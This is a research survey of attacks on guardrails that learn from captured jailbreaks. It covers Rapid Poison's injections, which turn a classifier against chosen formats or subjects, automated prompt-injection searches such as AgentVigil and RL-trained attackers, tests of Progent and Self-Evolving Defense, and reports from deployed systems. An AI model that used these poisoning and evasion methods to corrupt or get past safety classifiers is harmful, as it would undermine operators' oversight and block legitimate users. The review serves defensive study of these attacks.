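If the operator has captured m jailbreaks of one kind and the LLM writes 1,000 variants, it bases 1,000/m of them on each captured jailbreak. In the test with one example of each kind, whoever wrote that example influenced all 1,000 variants. Rapid Response is most valuable when a jailbreak is new and the operator has few examples of it, which is also when each example has the most influence. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew the details of a rapid-response system might find ways to exploit it.

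Rapid Poison, a paper by Huang and colleagues published at a machine learning conference in 2026, tests such an attack. In the experiments, the operator has captured 300 jailbreaks of each of three kinds, and the variant writer produces 1,000 variants of each kind. The operator retrains Llama Guard 4 on these variants and 3,000 harmless queries from WildChat. The attacker can submit only jailbreaks of one kind. Each submission yields about 3.33 variants (1,000/300), so the attacker needs 18 submissions to poison 1% of the 6,000 training samples, or about 60 samples.

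In practice, the variant writer uses each submission three or four times, so the number of variants lies between 54 and 72. The poisoning rate is an upper limit because the attack doesn't succeed on every variant. With 30 captured jailbreaks of each kind instead of 300, and the same number of variants, two submissions would be enough to exceed 1%. Huang and colleagues did not test that case, but it is closer to what Rapid Response was designed for.

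Adding more training data may not dilute the poison enough to stop an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the training set, so assuming that the attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data can overstate the difficulty of attacking a large training set. However, the paper studied hidden triggers in language models, and its attacker could edit the poisoned examples freely. Nobody has shown that this result holds for a guardrail that learns from captured jailbreaks.

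### How harmless text gets the wrong label

The attacker wants the classifier to learn that some kind of harmless text is dangerous, but can submit only real jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues therefore added an injection that makes the variant writer produce harmless text of the attacker's choice instead of new jailbreaks. The pipeline labels everything from the variant writer as a jailbreak, so the attacker can get mislabeled harmless text into the training data without changing any labels.

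Checking whether each submission is harmful does not prevent this. Huang and colleagues used an LLM to judge the submissions, and it classified 97% of the poisoned ones as harmful, compared with 90% of the unmodified jailbreaks. It classified 88% of the poisoned submissions as still pursuing the original harmful goal, compared with 89% of the unmodified ones. The poisoned submissions are jailbreaks, so correctly identifying them as harmful does not reveal the attack.

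The injection accounts for most of the damage. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues tried to make the classifier refuse harmless queries that mentioned a particular AI product. When they added the product's name or queries about it to the jailbreaks, but no injection, the classifier refused between 6% and 9.5% of such queries at a poisoning rate of 1%. This attack without an injection resembles the attacks of 2006 and 2008, which relied on misleading content with correct labels. It would still work against a variant writer that ignored all injections.

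### Refusing one format or one subject

With a poisoning rate of 1%, Huang and colleagues could make the classifier refuse nearly everything in a chosen format. They tested this on exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, presented in five formats. They then repeated the test with GPQA, a question set not used in the poisoning. An unpoisoned classifier refused almost none of these questions in any format.

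| Targeted format | MMLU questions refused | GPQA questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% |

Software uses JSON, HTML and YAML to store or exchange text, so an attack on one of these formats could disable an application that always uses it to send queries. The similar results on GPQA show that the classifier had learned to react to the format rather than only memorising the planted questions. Most of the attacks had little effect on other formats. The attack on multiple-choice questions was the least precise, and also caused the classifier to refuse 22% of the MMLU questions in plain text.

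Attacks on a subject were less complete but still severe. The classifier refused 98% of questions on professional law when that was the target, 96% on econometrics, 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high-school biology. The average refusal rate was 77.8% for targeted subjects and 4.7% for others. The attack on econometrics also affected related subjects, such as machine learning, so an operator would have a better chance of noticing it.

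These results show that the 3,000 harmless WildChat queries in the training data keep the classifier from refusing ordinary conversation but do little to stop it from refusing a kind of text that rarely appears among them. In another test, Huang and colleagues targeted coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The poisoned classifier refused all of them and none of the general queries from WildChat. An operator who checked the new version on WildChat, as Peng and colleagues did, would have found nothing wrong, and adjusting the threshold on the same queries would not have helped.

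Adding more harmless data of the same kind doesn't fully prevent these attacks. Huang and colleagues also increased refusals of general user queries, even though the classifier was training on harmless queries from the same source. Harmless examples in many formats and subjects would probably make the narrow attacks harder, but the operator would have to guess which subjects an attacker might choose.

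Huang and colleagues also found that an attacker with the same access could make the retrained classifier miss harmful prompts, including the kinds of jailbreaks it had just learned to block.

### Screening submissions

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In one, an LLM checks each submission for signs of an injection before it reaches the variant writer. The LLM missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Its miss rate was higher for submissions that targeted coding tasks (24.1%) and multiple-choice questions (18.5%).

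If an attacker sent 18 poisoned submissions, about two would get past the screening model on average, a poisoning rate of roughly 0.1%. Huang and colleagues do not report how much damage that would do. To get 18 through, the attacker would need to send about 175, assuming the model missed the same share each time. An operator who counts flagged submissions should notice that many, so screening helps even though it is imperfect.

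Deciding what to do with a flagged submission is harder. Huang and colleagues had the screening model identify the injection so that they could remove it and keep the jailbreak. In 35% of the correctly flagged cases, this removed the entire text, and in 56% it left traces of the injection. Discarding the whole submission is safer, but an attacker could then stop an update by adding an obvious injection to a new jailbreak, so that the classifier never trains on that example. The operator could avoid this by having a person write a clean example of the same technique, but this would lose some of the speed that Rapid Response is meant to provide. No one has tested this attack or the remedy.

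An operator could also filter out variants that aren't jailbreaks. In the attacks on formats and subjects, the planted text consisted of ordinary exam questions, which a model should be able to distinguish from jailbreaks fairly easily. Huang and colleagues mention such a filter but report no test of it, and they warn that it might remove real variants that are unusual or well disguised. Their own check for harmfulness rejected 10% of the unmodified jailbreaks, which gives a rough idea of the share of real variants a filter might remove. Losing a tenth of them seems acceptable when an LLM can write more, unless that tenth consists mainly of the best-disguised jailbreaks, which are the most important ones for training the classifier.

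### A variant writer that ignores injections

The other defence replaces the variant writer with Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions. Huang and colleagues tested it against the attack on professional law. The retrained classifier had refused 98% of harmless legal questions with their usual variant writer, a Gemini model, but refused none with SecAlign.

This defence deals with the cause of the wrong labels and doesn't require the operator to guess the attacker's target. Huang and colleagues expect a specialised model to write worse variants than a leading general one. The loss in quality may be small, because Peng and colleagues got their main results with another Llama model of the same size and found that the number of variants mattered more than the model that wrote them. But Huang and colleagues report only false refusals for this defence, so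 it is unknown how it affects the classifier's ability to block new jailbreaks.

The bigger uncertainty is how the defence would perform against a determined attacker. Huang and colleagues wrote their injections by hand and did not adapt them to either defence. They regard their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do, and point out that other researchers have broken both SecAlign and several injection detectors with adaptive attacks. The 0% shows only that SecAlign ignored one fixed set of injections. The screening model's 10.3% would probably rise if the attacker could test submissions against the model and reword the ones it caught. In the spam filter experiments, results were also good against fixed attacks but much worse once Koh and colleagues designed attacks around the defence.

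### Training without outsiders' attacks

One of the remedies Newsome and colleagues proposed in 2006 was to train on malicious samples that don't come from a malicious source. *DARWIN* (2026) takes this approach, continuously training a guardrail on new jailbreaks that an automated attacker invents. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other guardrail in the comparison. That figure doesn't include mistakes on harmless requests, so it can't show whether the guardrail has become too strict.

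Since the jailbreaks come from the operator's own system, an outsider can't poison the training data by submitting one. The guardrail can still miss a technique that the automated attacker never discovers, and blocking it quickly requires training on an example that someone else wrote. An operator could combine the two approaches by training mainly on generated jailbreaks and limiting how many variants come from any one captured example. With a limit of three variants per capture, 18 poisoned submissions would supply at most 54 training samples, however few other jailbreaks the operator had caught. The limit would also lose much of the benefit that Peng and colleagues obtained from a single example.

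## Automated search for attacks on a learning guardrail

Researchers wrote most of the attacks described so far by hand, before the test began. The ASR of these fixed attacks is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can use the same text or switch to text that works better. A high ASR on fixed text therefore shows that a guardrail is weak, but a guardrail with a low ASR may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

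Standard injections and automated search can produce very different attack success rates (ASR). In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard injections and an automated search against the same undefended agents. The table below gives the ASR for two of these agents.

| Suite | DiffusionGemma, fixed text | DiffusionGemma, search | Mercury 2.5, fixed text | Mercury 2.5, search |
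|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 7.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 36.8% |
| Slack | 5.3% | 95.2% | 8.8% | 91.4% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.2% | 33.6% |
| Workspace | 0.2% | 28.6% | 0.2% | 15.0% |

On the travel suite, a guardrail that did nothing would have had a perfect score against the fixed text.

Defended agents show a similar pattern. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that many published defences failed against stronger attackers. Some comparisons exaggerate the gap, though. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with a low ASR on fixed text had an ASR of up to 50% under adaptive attack. The fixed text covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so part of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

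### How a search works

In an automated search, a program proposes hostile text, runs the defended agent on it, scores the outcome and uses the score to revise the text. It repeats these steps until an attack succeeds or it has used up its query budget, the number of runs it is allowed.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many attempts it can make. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding environments. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

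*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many automatically varied inputs to find the ones that break it. The attacker can plant text in outside content and learns only whether each attack succeeded. This feedback gives little guidance while every attack is failing, so the search starts from a collection of known attack texts. It scores each text by the share of tasks on which it works, with a bonus for tasks on which no earlier text had worked. It then selects texts for an LLM to rewrite, balancing those that have scored well against those it has rarely tried.

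On AgentDojo, with o3-mini as the agent, AgentVigil's attacks succeeded 71% of the time, nearly double the rate of the benchmark's own attacks. The attack texts it found also worked 65% of the time on tasks that were not part of the search. An attacker could therefore run the search on a private copy of an agent and use the resulting attacks on someone else's.

Cardei and colleagues' search gets more information from each run. One LLM reads the record of a failed attack and explains why it failed, and the search uses the explanation to rewrite the text. The limit is 100 queries per case, but with the default settings the published algorithm tests only about 25 texts beyond its starting set, so a longer search might well do better.

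Ordinary code can be harder to attack than a model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM-driven attacker tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter that checked the model's output in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was easier than that of most guardrails because the operator knew exactly which secrets to look for.

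### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A search of this kind starts again for every case and can take hundreds of runs each time. The alternative is to train an LLM to write attacks, which costs more at first but then produces thousands of them cheaply. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe how the leading methods do this with reinforcement learning. The attacking model writes a group of texts for the same goal, and each text receives a reward r of 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the training signal for each text is

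A = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes texts with a positive A more likely and texts with a negative A less likely. If two texts in a group of eight succeed, each success has an A of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the attacker learns nothing from the group. AgentVigil has the same problem with success-or-failure feedback.

The attacking model gets the same reward whether a successful attack is new or a rewording of an old one, so it tends to settle on one strategy and repeat it. He et al. compared two such attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded about twice as often during training (68.75% compared with 33.39%). But when they trained Qwen3-4B to resist each attacker's successful texts, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's texts, compared with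 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. He et al.'s own method gives the attacker an extra reward for successes that earlier strategies can't explain.

This repetition could make a learning guardrail look better than it is. Once the guardrail learns to block the strategy the attacker uses most, the ASR drops sharply, even though other strategies may still work as well as before. *DARWIN*, which trains its guardrail on generated jailbreaks, reduces this risk by keeping a growing pool of strategies and choosing a different one after a failed attempt.

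### AgentVigil against Progent

Shi and colleagues included AgentVigil among the adaptive attacks in the 2026 revision of the Progent paper. Four of them had also worked on AgentVigil, so they knew the tool well. As in most of their experiments, GPT-4o wrote the policy and every expansion of it took effect, so the solver offered no protection.

Shi and colleagues report the result only as a bar in a chart, next to two hand-written attacks, and describe the increase in ASR from all three as marginal. Narisetty and colleagues put the range for Progent's adaptive tests at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The upper end is low, but about four times the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues report for the standard injection. Shi and colleagues give no query budget for the search, so it is hard to tell how much effort went into it.

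A larger problem is that AgentVigil's score counts only hijacked tasks. To hijack an agent behind Progent, an attacker needs the policy to permit the malicious action and the agent to attempt it. If a text got GPT-4o to permit a payment to the attacker's account but the agent ignored the instruction to pay, AgentVigil would score the text as a failure, the same as one that had no effect, even though it had defeated the update step. A text that got the supplier's account removed from the policy would also count as a failure. So although the test provides reasonable evidence about theft, it provides only weak evidence about how easily an attacker can corrupt the policy.

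Even if the approver refused every expansion of the policy, a search could still look for harmful calls that the initial policy allows and for text that causes the policy to narrow unnecessarily.

### Self-Evolving Defense under two jailbreak searches

Le and colleagues tested SED on HarmBench against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, the two automated attackers that had largely defeated Llama Guard 3. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, SED lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 17.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo and from 50% to 7.8% for X-Teaming. With GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the rate was between 15.6% and 30.3% without a defence and between 7.1% and 10.5% with SED.

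SED started each test with an empty memory, so its results include attacks that arrived before it had learned anything. In one run, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 of 100 harmful requests without a defence, after a median of 3 attempts. With SED, it succeeded on 10, after a median of 11.5 attempts.

Le and colleagues also used X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 to compare SED with a version whose memory they froze after the first 100 requests. The ASR over the whole run was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen version, and 9.4% when SED continued to learn. The rules from the first 100 requests therefore accounted for most of the reduction.

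These results show that SED can keep up with attackers who adapt to its answers, but neither attacker tries to corrupt what SED learns. Each successful attack helps SED, which can turn it into a rule against similar prompts. Noor and Jiang's attacker wants the guardrail to learn such a rule, as long as the rule also blocks legitimate work.

The HarmBench tests couldn't have detected such damage, because they contained only harmful requests. Le and colleagues checked for it separately by giving the agent 40 rules learned from harmful prompts in another benchmark, WildJailbreak. The share of harmless prompts the agent answered fell only from 97.6% to 96.0%. But nobody had designed those harmful prompts to produce overly broad rules.

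### A warning about rules enforced outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues discuss defences that, like Progent, check an agent's actions against rules outside the model. They warn that researchers have tested all of these defences only on fixed benchmarks, and that earlier defences tested this way looked strong until attackers adapted to them.

This is wrong about Progent. Shi and colleagues attacked their own policy model in both versions of their paper, and Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this later in theirs. Narisetty and colleagues' broader complaint, that nobody has run a common, independent test of these defences with adaptive attackers, is fair. It also partly applies to Progent, because its own developers ran the only automated search against it that was designed with the defence in mind, and that search was not scored on damage to the policy.

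Narisetty and colleagues propose a demanding test in which the attacker knows the policy, optimises text against it, disguises where data came from and tries to get users to approve harmful requests. Their own experiment covers only a small part of this and does not include a search. They wrote a single text that presents the harmful action as a routine step the user has already authorised, to get Progent's policy model to permit it.

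Narisetty and colleagues used the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy model. They tested the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites and ran everything three times. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR).

| Suite | No guardrail | Progent, standard injection | Progent, adaptive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
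| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive text did worse than the standard injection overall. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the action sound routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. An attack has to work on both the policy model and the agent, and wording that works on one may fail on the other. A search could look for text that works on both, which is one reason a single hand-written attempt is weak evidence of safety.

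In banking, the adaptive text doubled the ASR. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss this as a change within one standard deviation, but the 1.8-percentage-point difference is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3). The percentages correspond to 4 and 8 successes in 216 attempts, too few to show whether the adaptive text helped. Still, in Shi and colleagues' 2025 tests, a request for permissions helped the attacker more in banking than in any other suite.

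In this experiment, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1% with the standard injection. An agent that gets less done has fewer opportunities to do harm. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they had some interest in a favourable result. They nevertheless describe the result as preliminary and name an optimised attack as the next test.

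### Fixed policies and policies selected by a model

Cardei and colleagues searched for attacks on policies enforced outside the model's judgement. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. CoDA applies the policy at each revision, so the model can't settle on a forbidden tool or payee.

The paper compares two ways of writing the policy. In one, people checked and revised an LLM's draft over several rounds. In the other, an LLM selected the policy once, based on the user's request and the list of tools, and nobody reviewed it. Both policies were final before the agent read any outside text.

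With DiffusionGemma as the agent, the search never succeeded against the human-checked policies. It succeeded against the model-selected policies in banking, but not in Slack, travel or workspace.

| Who wrote the banking policy | ASR, fixed text | ASR, search |
|---|---|---|
| LLM draft checked by people | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 12.5% |

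Although these three models are far newer than the GPT-4o used in the Progent experiments, the search still breached about a tenth of the banking cases. This is probably because CoDA can restrict a payee only to values in the user's request or in trusted account records. If neither contains a value, the restriction is inactive, so for a task like the invoice example, a policy that permits payments would permit them to anyone.

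The human-checked policies avoided this, but under attack the agent completed 44.4% of banking tasks with them, compared with 50.7% to 54.9% with the model-selected policies. Cardei and colleagues also refined some of the human-checked policies using results from development tests, so the 0% is a best case rather than what an operator should expect on new tasks.

None of these policies changed during a task, so the comparison doesn't show whether updating is safe, but it suggests that a frozen guardrail's ASR on fixed text is also only a lower bound. A fair test of a learning guardrail against its frozen version would run a separate search against each. Otherwise the frozen version might look safer only because it was attacked less thoroughly.

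### Scoring damage to the update step

A search for attacks on a permission policy would score the updated policy as well as the agent's actions. For each hostile text, it would compare the policy that results from an email containing the text with the policy that results from the same email without it. It would score an integrity attack by whether the updated policy permits the attacker's chosen call, such as a payment to account X. It would score an availability attack by the share of calls needed for the user's task that the updated policy no longer permits. Progent's solver could help with this comparison, since it already looks for calls that a new policy permits and the old one blocked.

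For a guardrail with a memory, the damage appears in later tasks. Let F(k) be the false refusal rate k tasks after the attack, and let F₀(k) be the rate for a copy of the guardrail that learned from an ordinary attack instead. The harm due to the poison is then

D(k) = F(k) − F₀(k)

The sum of D(k) over later tasks measures persistence, which matters because a rule that causes a few refusals a day for months can do more harm than one that causes many for a single day. Noor and Jiang used the same kind of control, and Hu and Hooi's results show why it is needed. Hu and Hooi's guardrail refused 3.6% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark when its memory was empty and 9.6% after it had learned from four families of jailbreak. Without such a control, a search would count that increase of six percentage points as an effect of the attack.

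The choice of score also determines which attacks the search keeps. Choi and colleagues describe MEMBRANE as stable under poisoning because its ASR changed by less than one percentage point, but false refusals roughly tripled in their most damaging test. A search scored only on ASR would have discarded the poison that caused those refusals.

No published search appears to target a guardrail's update step in this way. The closest work concerns the general memory of AI agents. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), an LLM receives a description of the memory system and the attacker's objective, then proposes hostile texts and tests them in simulated episodes. The feedback it receives includes the agent's later behaviour and rough evidence of what the memory stored. When the search budget runs out, the search selects the text that most changes later behaviour among those that leave the agent useful enough.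 This usefulness condition would also suit an attack on a guardrail, because narrow damage is harder to notice.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides success into three stages: the memory stores something derived from the hostile text, a later request retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. If each stage succeeds half the time once the previous one has, the whole attack works one time in eight. Scoring the stages separately would provide much more information for a search, because it would show where the other seven attempts failed. For a guardrail, the third stage would be a change in its decision to allow or block something.

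Noor and Jiang needed 90 runs to measure the effect of one poisoned memory on nine legitimate tasks, so a search that tested 100 candidate texts as carefully would take 9,000 runs. The search could use fewer repetitions at first and run the full test only on the most promising texts.

The guardrail would also have to return to the same starting state before each trial. A researcher can reset it, but an attacker facing a deployed guardrail can't, and a first successful injection may produce a rule that blocks the next attempt. The attacker would do better to search against a private copy, which is feasible for SED because its code is public. AgentVigil's results suggest that hostile text can also work on new tasks, but they come from agents that did not learn between attacks. No one has tested whether text found using the copy would still work on a guardrail whose memory had developed differently.

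## Reports from deployed systems

All the attacks described so far targeted test copies of guardrails. Companies that run guardrails for customers have published how they update them, and some have also reported attempts to mislead systems that learn.

### Sangfor's update cycle

Ming and colleagues describe Sangfor's guardrail in the most detailed public account of a learning guardrail in production. Since April 2026, the company has updated it mainly through an automated pipeline. A new jailbreak technique can trigger an update. Sangfor's security team collects such techniques from customer feedback, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums, and describes each with at least 30 examples.

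A new kind of harmful request can also trigger an update, even if nothing in its wording looks like an attack. Most of these reach the team through customers, such as a bank that notices the guardrail letting through requests for help with gambling. The pipeline also searches live traffic for them. It represents each conversation as a point and measures its average distance to the 10 nearest training examples. If this distance is greater than for 99% of the training examples, the pipeline keeps the conversation and groups it with similar ones. Once a group has 30 conversations, the security team decides whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

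An update then goes through these steps:

1. The team confirms the threat and writes a description of it, which takes about two hours.
2. Several LLMs generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
3. An LLM checks the labels, and the pipeline drops many of the examples that the current guardrail already classifies confidently and correctly. This takes about three hours.
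4. The pipeline retrains the guardrail from its base model, using the examples kept from this and all earlier rounds, in about six hours.
5. The new version passes if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one.

The whole cycle takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the guardrail needs a further stage of training. If the update fails twice, the security team takes over. Ming and colleagues say people intervene only to confirm a threat and to take over a failed update, but they also mention a release review without saying who does it.

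From April to June 2026, the pipeline dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without a takeover, or about seven a month, roughly twice what the staff had managed by hand. The exception was an attack in a language that the LLMs write poorly. The 16 hours don't include the time it takes to notice a threat. Someone who sends a new kind of harmful request only occasionally could stay below 30 and escape the traffic search, though a customer's report could still trigger an update.

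F1 scores rose from 22–84% to 96–99% on the six threats that Ming and colleagues studied in detail. The old guardrail probably worked better on ordinary traffic than the starting scores suggest, because the test sets centered on harmful messages it had missed and harmless ones it had blocked.

### Would human confirmation stop poisoning?

Ming and colleagues did not test any poisoning attack. They say human confirmation makes the pipeline "hard to poison", but they offer no evidence for this and don't report how many proposed threats the security team rejected.

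Human confirmation should stop an attacker from passing off 30 harmless messages as a new threat. It is less likely to stop poison hidden in real attacks, such as Huang and colleagues' submissions, because a person would correctly confirm those as jailbreaks.

Other parts of Sangfor's design may offer more protection. When a new jailbreak technique appears, an LLM derives rewriting rules from the captured examples and applies them to requests from Sangfor's own collection of more than 100,000, which its staff have already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. An outsider can therefore influence the style of the training examples, but has much less influence over their subjects and labels than in Rapid Response, where an LLM writes whole new jailbreaks. The harmless half of the data includes requests in the same style, which should make it harder to trick the guardrail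 into blocking an entire format.

When the harm is new, the LLMs imitate the captured messages directly, which gives outsiders more influence. But the security team also describes what the guardrail should still allow. In the gambling case, the description allows discussion of gambling as a social problem and analysis meant to prevent fraud, and the harmless training examples all concern related subjects. Self-Evolving Defense had no such counterexamples when it turned a single attack into an overly broad rule.

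Sangfor's label check resembles a defence that Huang and colleagues proposed but did not test, in which generated examples that aren't really harmful are discarded. However, the LLM that checks Sangfor's labels works from the same description and examples as the LLMs that generate the data, so hostile text in a captured message could mislead both the checker and the generators.

The test before release might not reveal a poisoned update. It covers the new threat and earlier ones, so a guardrail that had started to refuse questions about contract law, for example, could still pass. The poisoned examples would also remain in the training data for every later version. Sangfor can discard a bad update completely by returning to the previous version, but only if someone notices the problem.

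### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic introduced a similar process in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These protections are meant for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Classifiers read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information, initially about biological weapons.

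According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic learns about new jailbreaks mainly from slower, more accurate classifiers that review conversations afterwards, a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. It also collects users' complaints about wrongly blocked requests. It ranks jailbreaks by severity and plans to retrain the classifiers within days to weeks, using Rapid Response among other methods.

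Paying people to report jailbreaks matters because the simplest way to prevent a guardrail update is to keep a jailbreak secret. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000, with larger rewards for jailbreaks that work on many questions and get better answers. Participants have to apply, so Anthropic knows something about who is submitting these attacks. It can't use applications to choose whose conversations its monitoring picks up.

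To test how well the retraining works, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people it had recruited to attack an earlier version of the classifiers and split the prompts by date. Retraining on LLM-written variants of the earlier prompts reduced the attack success rate on the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

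This is a more realistic test than a random split, because a deployed guardrail also has to learn from past attacks to stop future ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so the 0.53% doesn't measure how well the retrained classifier would withstand attackers who could probe it.

Retraining also made the classifier stricter. On some datasets of harmless questions, such as the biology questions in GPQA, false refusals rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had started to block more questions about general biology. Nobody caused this deliberately. Anthropic found the problem by testing on harmless questions close to the forbidden subject, and suggested adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

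An average over all traffic would be much less likely to reveal such a problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, gives a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for an earlier version of the classifiers. If an attacker made such a classifier refuse every question on a subject that accounts for 0.1% of traffic, the overall rate would rise only to about 0.48%. The same researchers found two classes of attack that got past the earlier classifiers, and redesigned the system in response rather than only retraining it.

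Neither 2025 document's account of rapid response describes a check for poisoned examples. Anthropic does consider how a response would affect legitimate users, which might limit over-restriction. The published safeguards report is redacted, and Anthropic left out information that could help attackers, so the company may well have checks that it doesn't disclose.

### Browser agents

Anthropic and OpenAI also use attacks to improve agents that operate a web browser. Much of this training changes the agent, but some of it updates separate guardrails. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of prompt injections from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library, which it uses to train later models and improve its deployed safeguards. Outsiders can therefore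 add material to the library through successful attacks, much as they can with Self-Evolving Defense. Anthropic doesn't explain how it vets this material.

Anthropic's figures show how much the measured success rate depends on the attacks used. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the latest safeguards. In the later post, Anthropic reported that 16.7% of attacks written by professional testers succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards from that time. The tests differed in other ways too, but the stronger attacks are the most likely reason for most of the difference.

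With newer safeguards, none of these stronger attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had also changed its models, its probes that scan web pages for injections, and its classifier that checks actions, so these results don't show how much the growing library contributed. The post doesn't give false refusal rates, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards block legitimate requests. An agent that had learned to distrust every payment request in an email would do well on these tests but fail to pay a supplier's legitimate invoice.

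OpenAI relies more on attacks that it generates itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, sees the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection several times. OpenAI has access to this reasoning and outsiders don't, which should help it find attacks before they do. After the attacker discovered a new class of injections in 2025, OpenAI retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

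Real attacks also feed into this process. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also imitates techniques from such attacks in its own tests. If OpenAI trains the agent only on these imitations, an outsider can influence which techniques the agent learns about but can't put chosen text directly into the training data. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also trains on the original text or how it checks what it collects, and it gives no success rates for the updated agent.

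### Attempts to mislead deployed systems

The clearest published evidence that attackers target the update step of a deployed filter comes from Gmail. Spammers reported large amounts of their own spam as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research at the time, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups did this regularly.

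These were integrity attacks, and the spammers supplied false labels directly, which Huang and colleagues' attacker couldn't do. Guardrails that learn from complaints about blocked messages have a similar weakness, since an attacker can complain about messages the guardrail correctly blocked.

Bursztein recommends three defences. The operator can limit how much training data any one user or small group contributes, or give a user's reports less weight as the user submits more of them. It can run the old and new filters on the same live traffic and compare their decisions. It can also require each new filter to classify a curated set of attacks and normal messages correctly before release. Comparing the filters doesn't require the operator to guess what an attacker will target, but it could miss a change that affects very few messages.

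He also warns about people using reports to get legitimate content penalised. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores, and a post on a black market discussed how to use Google against a competitor. These cases show that people will abuse a feedback system to harm someone else, although an app store's ranking isn't a guardrail.

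Another case involved VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus products. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in files from one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to make many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, some of the variants wouldn't run but were still classified as ransomware. The case comes from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which lists it as poisoning.

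The evidence for poisoning is weaker here than in the Gmail case. The uploads received ransomware labels, and a malware detector trained on them might have learned misleading patterns. But the record doesn't show that any detector became less accurate, or who made the uploads or why. Someone testing whether rewritten ransomware could escape detection might have left the same traces.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown that an attacker could deliberately poison a malware detector through the antivirus labels it learns from. They added small malicious patterns to harmless Android apps, which led antivirus products to label the apps as malware. A detector trained on those labels could then learn to block legitimate software. This was a controlled demonstration, not an attack discovered in use.

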